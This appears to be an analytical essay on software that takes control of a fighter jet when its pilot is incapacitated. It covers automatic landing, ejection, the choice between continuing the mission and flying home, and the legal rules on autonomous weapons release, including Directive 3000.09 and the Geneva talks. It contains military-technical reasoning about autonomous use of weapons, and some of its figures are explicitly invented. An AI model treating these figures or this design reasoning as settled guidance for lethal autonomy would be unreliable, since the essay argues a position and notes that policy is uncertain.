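The 2 g turn is clearly better if the nearest enemy is 80 kilometres away, but if a missile is ten seconds away, the software has to turn harder, even though the higher load prolongs the blackout. The Have Remy agent flew such manoeuvres only with healthy test pilots aboard.

Other pilots need to know that the software has taken over, or a wingman may mistake the sudden turn for a tactic and follow it. In peacetime the software can set the transponder to 7700, the general emergency code, and broadcast a recorded message. Over enemy territory, an encrypted data-link message is safer, because an open broadcast would tell the enemy that a fighter was flying home with an incapacitated pilot. The message should give the pilot's condition and the aircraft's intended route and height. If the pilot was directing uncrewed jets, somebody else must take charge of them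 at once. The Shenyang idea of choosing a new command node addresses that need.

The software makes weapons still on the aircraft safe by setting the master arming function to safe and blocking further releases. A bomb that is already falling is harder to deal with, because some bombs follow a laser spot that the launching aircraft holds on the target. If the aircraft turns away, the bomb could lose its guidance and land somewhere else. The software might have to hold the spot for a few more seconds, unless the commander's rules require it to break off.

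Keeping unused weapons aboard is a better default than dropping them, unless their weight makes the landing dangerous, because a bomb dropped unarmed can still kill people on the ground. Dropping weapons does make landing easier, since a jet that sheds a fifth of its weight can approach about 11% slower.

### Choosing a base

A passenger can start Garmin Autoland by pressing a button, or the system can start by itself, for instance when the cabin loses pressure and the pilot does not respond. It then compares airports by distance, runway length, wind, weather, terrain and remaining fuel. The runway must have a satellite-guided approach.

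A fighter's software would also have to know which bases were under attack, which had an open runway and which could treat the pilot. The nearest is not always best. What counts for a wounded pilot is

time to treatment = distance / speed + time from the runway to a surgeon

Suppose one base is 150 kilometres away and a 40-minute ambulance ride from a hospital, while another is 400 kilometres away with a surgical team ten minutes from the runway. At 250 metres per second, the pilot would reach a surgeon in 50 minutes through the nearer base and 37 minutes through the farther one. But if the aircraft is leaking fuel, it may only be able to reach the nearer base.

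The software may detect that the pilot has stopped responding but be unable to determine whether the cause is blood loss or a faint that will pass before the jet finishes its turn. A remote operator could consult doctors and change the destination. If no order arrives, the aircraft needs to follow a plan stored before take-off, as a drone does when it loses its link.

### Landing with nobody flying

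Once Autoland has chosen a runway, it flies there, avoiding bad weather and terrain, and broadcasts recorded radio messages telling air traffic control and other pilots what it is doing. It lowers the landing gear and flaps, controls the engine power, lands, brakes and shuts the engine down. The US regulator first approved it in 2020, for the Piper M600, a single-engined light aircraft.

Autoland's first complete use in a real emergency was on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. Autoland started automatically, announced by radio that the pilot was incapacitated, and landed the aircraft at an airport near Denver. Both pilots were conscious and had put on oxygen masks. According to their company, they chose to let the system continue because of the cloud, icing and mountains around them.

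The flight is good evidence that Autoland can land an aircraft outside a test programme. It is less clear evidence of a rescue, because two capable people were watching and could have switched the system off. It is also a real example of the false alarm that worries fighter pilots. The mistake did no harm here, but if a fighter's software had acted on the same evidence and turned for home during an attack, the pilots might have been less willing to let it continue.

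Fighters have been landing automatically on aircraft carriers, which is much harder than landing on a runway, since the 1950s. A US Navy F3D Skyknight made the first fully automatic carrier landing in August 1957, on USS Antietam. In the classic system, a radar on the ship tracks the approaching aircraft, a computer predicts the deck's movement, and the ship radios corrections to the aircraft's autopilot. In July 2011, software developed for the X-47B, an experimental drone, landed a crewed F/A-18D on USS Dwight D. Eisenhower with the pilot's hands off the controls. The X-47B landed on a carrier two years later.

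These landings leave little doubt that software can land a fighter precisely, but they depend on a ship's crew that is expecting the aircraft, working equipment on the ship, and usually an alert pilot who has prepared the jet for landing. Many newer systems still need a pilot because they only assist with the landing. The Star's *China’s J-36 design team unveils aircraft carrier landing system* (2025) reports that the J-36's designers have described a computer system to help pilots land on a carrier.

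A takeover system would do better to land on a long runway ashore than on a carrier when it can. A late touchdown ashore uses up runway, but an aircraft that misses a carrier's arresting cables must reach full power within moments or it will fall into the sea. Many air bases also have arresting cables, and an F-16 has a hook that can catch one. If the software could lower the hook, the cable could stop the jet even if its brakes had failed.

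After landing, an unconscious pilot cannot shut down the engine, open the canopy or insert the safety pins that stop an ejection seat from firing. Even if rescuers reached the jet in two minutes, they could need several more to make it safe to approach. The F-16 also carries hydrazine, a toxic fuel for its emergency power unit. The aircraft's message to the base should therefore include a request for an ambulance and a crew trained on that type of fighter, along with a list of the systems that are still live.

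### Whether to eject an unconscious pilot

If the aircraft can't land, software would have to fire the ejection seat. Some aircraft have already had automatic ejection. The Soviet Yak-38, a naval fighter that could take off and land vertically, ejected its pilot if it rolled too far in the hover, and the F-35B has automatic ejection for failures in vertical flight. A hovering jet that loses lift on one side can turn over before the pilot has time to decide. Ejection is plainly the best chance when the aircraft is about to crash like this, but the choice is much closer when the aircraft is stable and the pilot has fainted.

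An ejection seat leaves the cockpit very quickly. If it reaches 15 metres per second over one metre of travel, its acceleration is

15² / (2 × 1) = 112 metres per second squared

or more than 11 g. Spinal fractures are common even among pilots who sit upright with their heads against the headrest. An unconscious pilot's head has usually dropped forward, which is a bad position for the neck. After the parachute opens, a limp pilot can't steer away from trees or prepare for the landing. Some parachutes release themselves in seawater and some life jackets inflate automatically, but the pilot still has to climb into a raft.

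Suppose that an unconscious pilot survives ejection 70% of the time. Let p be the chance that an automatic landing succeeds, and suppose that when a landing goes wrong, the software detects it in time to eject the pilot on 80% of occasions. The chance of surviving a landing attempt is then

p + (1 − p) × 0.8 × 0.7

With a sound aircraft and p at 95%, this comes to nearly 98%. Even if damage cuts p to 60%, it is 82%, which is better than ejecting straight away. With these invented figures, ejecting first is better only if p falls below about 32%. The result depends heavily on detecting a bad landing in time, because an ejection seat can save a pilot at ground level but not if the jet is already upside down.

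The software should also consider people on the ground. An empty aircraft may fly on after an ejection, as the MiG-23 did, so before ejecting the pilot the software should aim the aircraft at open sea or empty land and arrange for the engine to stop. A badly damaged jet with an unconscious pilot should not approach a base over a town, even if trying to land gives the pilot the best chance of survival. Waiting over a safe area is worthwhile if there is enough fuel, because a pilot who wakes can eject in a better posture or perhaps land the aircraft.

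### Whether to continue the mission

Others may depend on what the aircraft is doing. If it is jamming an enemy radar and leaves without warning, the radar may detect the rest of the formation. The incapacitated pilot may also be safer staying with the formation for a few minutes than being flown home alone past enemy fighters. These are the best reasons for software that can continue the mission, and they apply more to escorting and jamming than to attacking.

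The pilot's medical condition, however, is a reason to fly home directly. Someone with a severe wound may not survive a detour, and the software probably can't tell a severe wound from a short blackout. An air force that was willing to finish the mission without a pilot's judgement could also have sent an uncrewed aircraft. Under the Shenyang paper's formation idea, another aircraft takes over the jamming or the lead, so the mission can continue while the jet with the incapacitated pilot goes home. This works only if another aircraft has the right equipment and is close enough.

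A short delay before turning for home is easier to defend. The pilot may be fit to fly again half a minute after G-LOC, so the software could spend the first minute levelling out, avoiding immediate threats and moving away from the enemy without abandoning the sortie. It should not release weapons during that minute, even if the law might permit it. If the pilot still hasn't responded after that, the software should fly the aircraft home.

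### When a pilot wakes

A recovered pilot can take back control from Autoland by disconnecting the autopilot. The King Air pilots left Autoland on, and their company said one reason was its all-or-nothing design. Taking control would have meant losing all of its help in bad weather, with a pressurisation fault they did not yet understand.

A fighter could return control to the pilot in stages. A pilot who answered a simple question correctly could first give orders, such as choosing another base or stopping a descent, which the software would carry out within its limits. The pilot could regain the stick after completing the deliberate task that guards against reflex movements, and control of weapons would come last. This would protect a confused pilot from sudden mistakes, but it would frustrate a clear-headed one whose jet was under attack. A commander might therefore allow a quicker return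 in combat and accept that some pilots would take the stick too soon.

The cause of the incapacitation matters as much as the pilot's answers in deciding whether to return control. The Hawk pilots whose flying was still impaired after their oxygen returned could no doubt have pressed a button when asked. If the aircraft has recorded an oxygen failure, that is a good reason for it to keep control and let the pilot advise.

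A pilot who wakes during the approach may also have too little time to take over safely. On a normal 3-degree descent at 70 metres per second, a jet loses 3.7 metres of height each second. A pilot who wakes at 100 metres has 27 seconds before touchdown, and may be confused for the first 12. Returning control to the pilot then would probably be more dangerous than letting the software land. But the pilot might see a truck on the runway that the sensors had missed. A button that orders the software to climb away and try again would let the pilot act on this without having to fly.

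## Weapons, legal responsibility and human control when the mode changes

Software can take over from a pilot in the middle of an attack. Taking control to level the wings does not give it permission to fire weapons, so someone has to decide before take-off whether it may ever do so.

Suppose a fighter and an enemy fighter are 60 kilometres apart and closing at 600 metres per second. The pilot designates the enemy as a target and plans to fire at 40 kilometres, 33 seconds away. After 20 seconds the pilot loses consciousness. The radar is still tracking the target, the missile is ready, and the aircraft could fire 13 seconds later.

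In today's fighters, designating a target and releasing a weapon are usually separate acts. In the F-16's automatic bombing mode, for instance, the pilot holds down a button, and the computer drops the bomb at the right moment only if the button is still down. Under that arrangement, the pilot in the example has not yet consented to the release, so the missile stays on the aircraft. The case is more difficult if the air force has allowed the software to fire at anything the pilot designates, because the release then depends on a decision the pilot made 33 seconds earlier, before losing consciousness.

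### How long an approval lasts

The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out the main duties of anyone who attacks. The United States has not ratified it but accepts the core duties as customary law.

- **Distinction:** attack only combatants and military objectives.
- **Proportionality:** do not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
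- **Precaution:** do everything feasible to verify the target, and cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

The pilot could meet the duty of distinction when designating the enemy fighter. The duty to cancel lasts until release, or longer if someone can still steer the missile away. In the example, nobody on board can fulfil this duty for the last 13 seconds. During that time, an airliner might appear behind the target or the enemy pilot might eject. The Protocol forbids attacks on people parachuting from an aircraft in distress. Software could check for a civil transponder signal, but judging whether harm is "excessive" is harder to automate because there is no agreed scale for weighing civilian deaths against military advantage.

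The approval also depends on the target being the same one. While the radar track is unbroken, this is a fairly safe assumption. If the track breaks, the target could be anywhere within a circle whose area is

area = π × (speed × time)²

An aircraft flying at 300 metres per second could be anywhere in an area of 28 square kilometres 10 seconds after it was last located, and in about 1,000 square kilometres after a minute. The approval to attack it now covers anything in that area that the software identifies as that aircraft.

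Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the same problem on the ground. A commander approves a drone attack on a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. Letting the drones hunt for individual tanks would arguably break the chain of human judgement, and it is unclear whether the commander would be responsible for an unlawful strike. A fighter formation can scatter in seconds, so if a pilot approves an attack and then loses consciousness, the approval should lapse as soon as the aircraft loses track of the target, and after a short fixed time in any case.

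### The American directive

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It covers armed aircraft with people aboard as well as drones, and its categories depend on who selects the target:

- A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.
- An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
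- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system can do the same, but its design lets an operator step in and stop it.

A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific target group, but a model of aircraft does not. Software in a semi-autonomous system may also choose when to fire. The definitions don't depend on whether the operator is conscious, so the fighter in the example is semi-autonomous if it can fire only at the enemy its pilot designated, even though the pilot is unconscious when it fires. If it could pick a new target, it would be autonomous.

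Designers of both kinds of system must let the people in charge exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the wording as ambiguous, and the think tank CNAS (2023) noted that the 2023 revision left it unchanged. According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. Under this wording, a lawyer could argue either that the pilot exercised enough judgement by designating the target or that judgement was missing at the moment that mattered.

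Another clause, more useful here, requires a system to complete an engagement within limits of time, area and other conditions that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator. An unconscious pilot can't give that input, so without a remote operator the aircraft would have to break off as soon as the attack went outside those limits.

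Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the weapon enters service. The first decision belongs to the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The requirement applies to weapons that have both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, and to existing weapons that gain an autonomous mode. The whole fighter would therefore need review if its takeover software could choose targets, even if that software rarely ran, but not if the software could only fly the aircraft home.

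The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Legislative text collected by the Emerging Technology Observatory requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of a waiver within 30 days. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, so the public cannot find out whether a fighter with a takeover mode has been reviewed.

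Learned software also makes the process harder. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a system must be tested again if its operating state changes, for example through machine learning. Helsing trained a new version of its Gripen agent every week. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, point out that testing one version can take longer than building the next, and propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence firms. These advisers could help engineers decide, for example, when an approval should expire. But they can't replace the review, because a firm could ignore their advice.

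### What changed in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. On 23 September, Wood and Hamilton still described the two-stage senior review as current procedure. The 2023 text is therefore the best guide to American policy, though that may soon change.

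A U.S. Senate committee's draft of the annual defence act would write the review into law, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). It would also require records of how a system selected its targets, a way for operators to stop it, and "fail-safe mechanisms to enable manual control". The House draft left more to the Pentagon, and in the summer it was uncertain whether the Senate's rules would pass.

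The requirement for manual control works when the pilot is alert. When the pilot is incapacitated, it has the same flaw as the X-62A's safety trips, which return control to the person in the seat even if they cannot fly. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring a fail-safe that makes the weapons safe no matter who is flying.

The directive does not require a human operator in the loop. It defines weapons that choose targets without an operator and sets out how to approve them. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official as saying that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop", which may describe how American forces behave.

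### Britain, NATO and China

Britain and NATO use similar phrases. The British standard is "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website quoting a defence ministry publication of November 2024. The broader British policy, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and for clear human responsibility.

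The British wording allows people to exercise control in advance by setting limits on a weapon before it is used. The policy accepts, for example, that a warship's defences may have to fire at a hypersonic missile faster than a person could react. A Tempest that fired at a designated target after its pilot fainted might meet this standard if someone had set tight limits beforehand, but the policy does not specify how tight they would have to be.

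China supports a ban on autonomous weapons but defines the banned weapons very narrowly. Its 2018 position paper for the UN expert group lists five basic characteristics: they are lethal, no human intervenes or has control at any point during the task, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill regardless of conditions and targets, and they learn in ways that exceed human expectations. In 2022 China proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" weapons with these characteristics and regulating the others.

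A fighter that continued an attack while its pilot was unconscious would almost certainly fall outside that ban, because it would be firing at a chosen target, and a wingman could order it to stop or the pilot could wake. China could therefore support the ban and still build the aircraft that the Shenyang researchers propose, including one that continues the mission.

### Who answers for the missile

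Suppose the fighter fires at second 33, and the missile hits an airliner that crossed behind the target after the pilot passed out.

The pilot's decision has to be judged by what the pilot knew at the time. If the designation was sound and the airspace looked clear, it is hard to blame the pilot for what followed, unless they switched on a mode they knew to be unsafe.

The commander who allowed the software to fire without a conscious pilot is a stronger candidate for legal responsibility. The doctrine of command responsibility makes commanders liable if they knew or should have known of their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. It fits this case poorly because software is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. It makes more sense to judge the commander's own decision to permit the mode, with that time limit, in that airspace.

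A remote operator or wingman would share responsibility if they could see the attack and had time to stop it. An air force shouldn't be able to make someone responsible just by listing them on a roster and giving them two seconds' notice. Engineers and the officials who approved the aircraft might be at fault for a known defect.

Perhaps none of these people is guilty of a crime. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and a series of reasonable decisions can still kill 200 passengers. The state would still be responsible under international law and could owe compensation. The Pentagon official quoted by NOTUS placed responsibility on the operator and that person's commanders rather than on the software. The principle is right, but it doesn't settle who is responsible when the operator is unconscious.

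In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, when radio intercepts, snipers and machine-gunners all pointed to the same enemy position. Ramos authorised fire, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were Ramos's own. After an AI takes over from a pilot, there might be nobody who could accept responsibility in this way unless the air force names a responsible person for each stage of the flight before take-off.

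Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, recommend oversight throughout a system's life cycle. That suits this case, because people made the decisive choices months earlier, when they wrote the software and set its limits. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, would go further and treat the entire kill chain, from finding a target to striking it, as the weapon system. The pilot may have relied on a track from another aircraft's radar, so an investigator who examined only the fighter could miss the error.

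### The Geneva decision

On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after more than a decade of discussion. They left open whether the rules will be legally binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes this to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

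Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of reporting by the *Guardian*, treats the outcome as a failure because more than 100 states had wanted a new law. Seven countries, among them Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had pressed for a treaty within a year. The conference works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a text. The same rule will apply to the work that now begins.

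Existing law and national policy still govern a fighter with an unconscious pilot, and the decision does not change that yet. The F-47 should first fly in 2028, and agreement among 128 parties may take much longer, so designers could well settle the weapons logic of the next fighters before they know the international rules.

### The dispute over binding limits

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has argued for banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects people can't sufficiently predict. It would restrict the rest by type of target, duration, area and scale, and would require people to be able to intervene in time. Campaigners also want a treaty soon. In *Killer robots*, Foulkes (2026) reports warnings from humanitarian groups that military AI is advancing far faster than diplomacy.

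Governments that oppose a treaty reply that existing law already covers these weapons. They could add that compliance would be hard to verify. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which the company has marketed with an operator on the loop. According to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, an operator still had to approve each attack. The difference between these two forms of control may be a software setting and a standing order, so an inspector could learn little from the aircraft. This is a serious weakness, but binding limits would still affect what law-abiding states buy, and a requirement to keep targeting records would give investigators some evidence after an attack.

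Supporters of greater autonomy, in both air forces and industry, argue that combat is too fast for human approval and that jamming will cut the links that approval depends on. The argument about speed is strongest at short range. A missile closing at 1,250 metres per second covers 5 kilometres in 4 seconds, which is too little time to consult anyone. It takes 32 seconds to cover 40 kilometres, and a person with a working link and a clear display could decide in that time.

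Jamming is the better argument for autonomous weapons use, since changing the distance to the operator does not restore a lost link. According to Just Security, Ukrainian intelligence says that Russia's V2U drone can find, select and attack targets without an operator. If an air force's uncrewed aircraft stop fighting whenever they lose contact, its enemy has a strong reason to jam them. The counterargument is that a jammed aircraft needs autonomy only to fly, and can go home without shooting. But it would then abandon its mission, which could matter a great deal in a major war. The US Air Force has so far accepted this limitation, stating that CCAs will not use weapons autonomously.

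Other critics doubt that a person on the loop controls anything at combat speed. At a hearing in Washington in September, they warned that AI targeting may outpace human checks (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A strong example is from March 2003, when a Patriot air defence system near the border between Iraq and Kuwait classified a returning RAF Tornado as an anti-radar missile. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. A person was supervising the system but had little information from any other source. Fighter pilots who have stopped watching a reliable agent closely would be in a similar position.

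The best answer to these critics is for a commander to set the area, time and permitted targets before activating the system, while there is still time to think. This works if the situation stays close to what the commander expected, but it may not once fighting starts.

Ramos, who opposes handing lethal decisions to machines in ground combat, concedes that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, where there is less clutter. A fighter is easier to tell from its surroundings than a gunman in a street. But in July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The disaster is evidence against relying on uncluttered airspace to prevent mistakes, and against assuming that a human decision is safer than a machine's.

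### Self-defence with an unconscious pilot

The case for letting the aircraft defend itself is stronger, because the pilot's life is at stake and the pilot can do nothing. For more than 40 years, warships have carried guns that can engage incoming missiles automatically. Directive 3000.09 makes some allowance for automatic defense, and the possible responses to a missile attack fall under different rules.

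| Response | Probable treatment under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|
| Turn away or release decoy flares | Outside the directive, because neither uses a weapon |
| Jam the missile's radar | No senior review, because the force is non-lethal and aimed at equipment |
| Shoot down the missile | No senior review if an operator supervises |
| Fire at the aircraft that launched it | Senior review, unless an operator selected that aircraft |

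The exemption for shooting down a missile covers the defence of "platforms with onboard personnel" and requires a design that lets operators intervene and stop the engagement. The fighter meets the literal terms because it has a pilot aboard and a switch that lets the pilot stop the engagement. But an unconscious pilot cannot use the switch, so the reason for the exemption no longer applies unless a wingman or remote operator can take over supervision.

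Firing back is different because the warning system may have misidentified the attacker or reported a missile that doesn't exist, and the attacker may be turning for home by the time a return shot could reach it. The pilot's condition makes none of these problems less likely. Destroying the attacker may not help either, because a missile with its own seeker can continue after the aircraft that fired it is gone.

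Additional Protocol I protects people who are unconscious or incapacitated by wounds and can't defend themselves, provided they commit no hostile act. This protection has little practical effect in the air, because the aircraft remains a lawful target and an enemy can't see into the cockpit. Still, a fighter that keeps shooting after its pilot is incapacitated gives the enemy a strong reason to keep attacking, so the pilot is probably safer if the aircraft evades, jams and leaves.

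### Rules that designers could build in

Designers could turn these principles into several different rules for the weapons.

| Rule | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Make all weapons safe on takeover | The attack in progress, and any chance to fire back |
| Fire only while the pilot holds down a consent button | Attacks on which the pilot's hand is needed elsewhere |
| Finish the designated attack within a few seconds if the track is unbroken | A person able to cancel |
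| Pass weapons authority to a wingman or remote operator | Any use of weapons when the link fails |
| Allow jamming and decoys only | The ability to destroy an attacker |
| Let the software choose targets | Human judgement about each target |

People who lose consciousness often let go of what they are holding, so a pilot who passed out would usually release the consent button, ending approval without the need for a medical sensor. Consent could remain active if a hand stayed clenched or an arm fell across the button, so software should also cancel consent when it declares the pilot incapacitated.

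Making the weapons safe costs an air force very little. Take the US Air Force's rate of 25.9 blackouts per million sorties, and suppose that each sortie lasts 1.3 hours and includes one 30-second gap between designation and release. If blackouts were spread evenly over the flight, the chance of one falling in that gap would be

25.9 / 1,000,000 × 30 / 4,680 = about 1 in 6 million sorties

Blackouts are most common in hard turns, and this peacetime rate leaves out wounds. But even if the true rate were a hundred times higher, the rule would cancel one attack in 60,000 sorties. Removing the risk that an aircraft attacks when nobody can call it off is worth that small loss. Incapacitation is therefore a poor reason to build a fighter that can fire on its own. An air force that wants one for other reasons, such as jamming, should justify it on those grounds and put it through the senior review.

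The directive doesn't require this choice. Its definition of minimising failures excludes doing so "by never engaging targets". A commander could decide that a designated bomber carrying a nuclear weapon justifies the rule of finishing the attack, and accept the risk for that flight.

Many long-range missiles follow updates from the launching aircraft until their own seekers can find the target. If the takeover software cut those updates along with everything else, a missile already in the air might fly on to the target's predicted position, switch on its seeker and lock on to another aircraft nearby. The software should keep sending updates while it has a good track of the target, unless a person orders it to stop. If the missile can destroy itself on command, a wingman with a working link should also be able to give that command.
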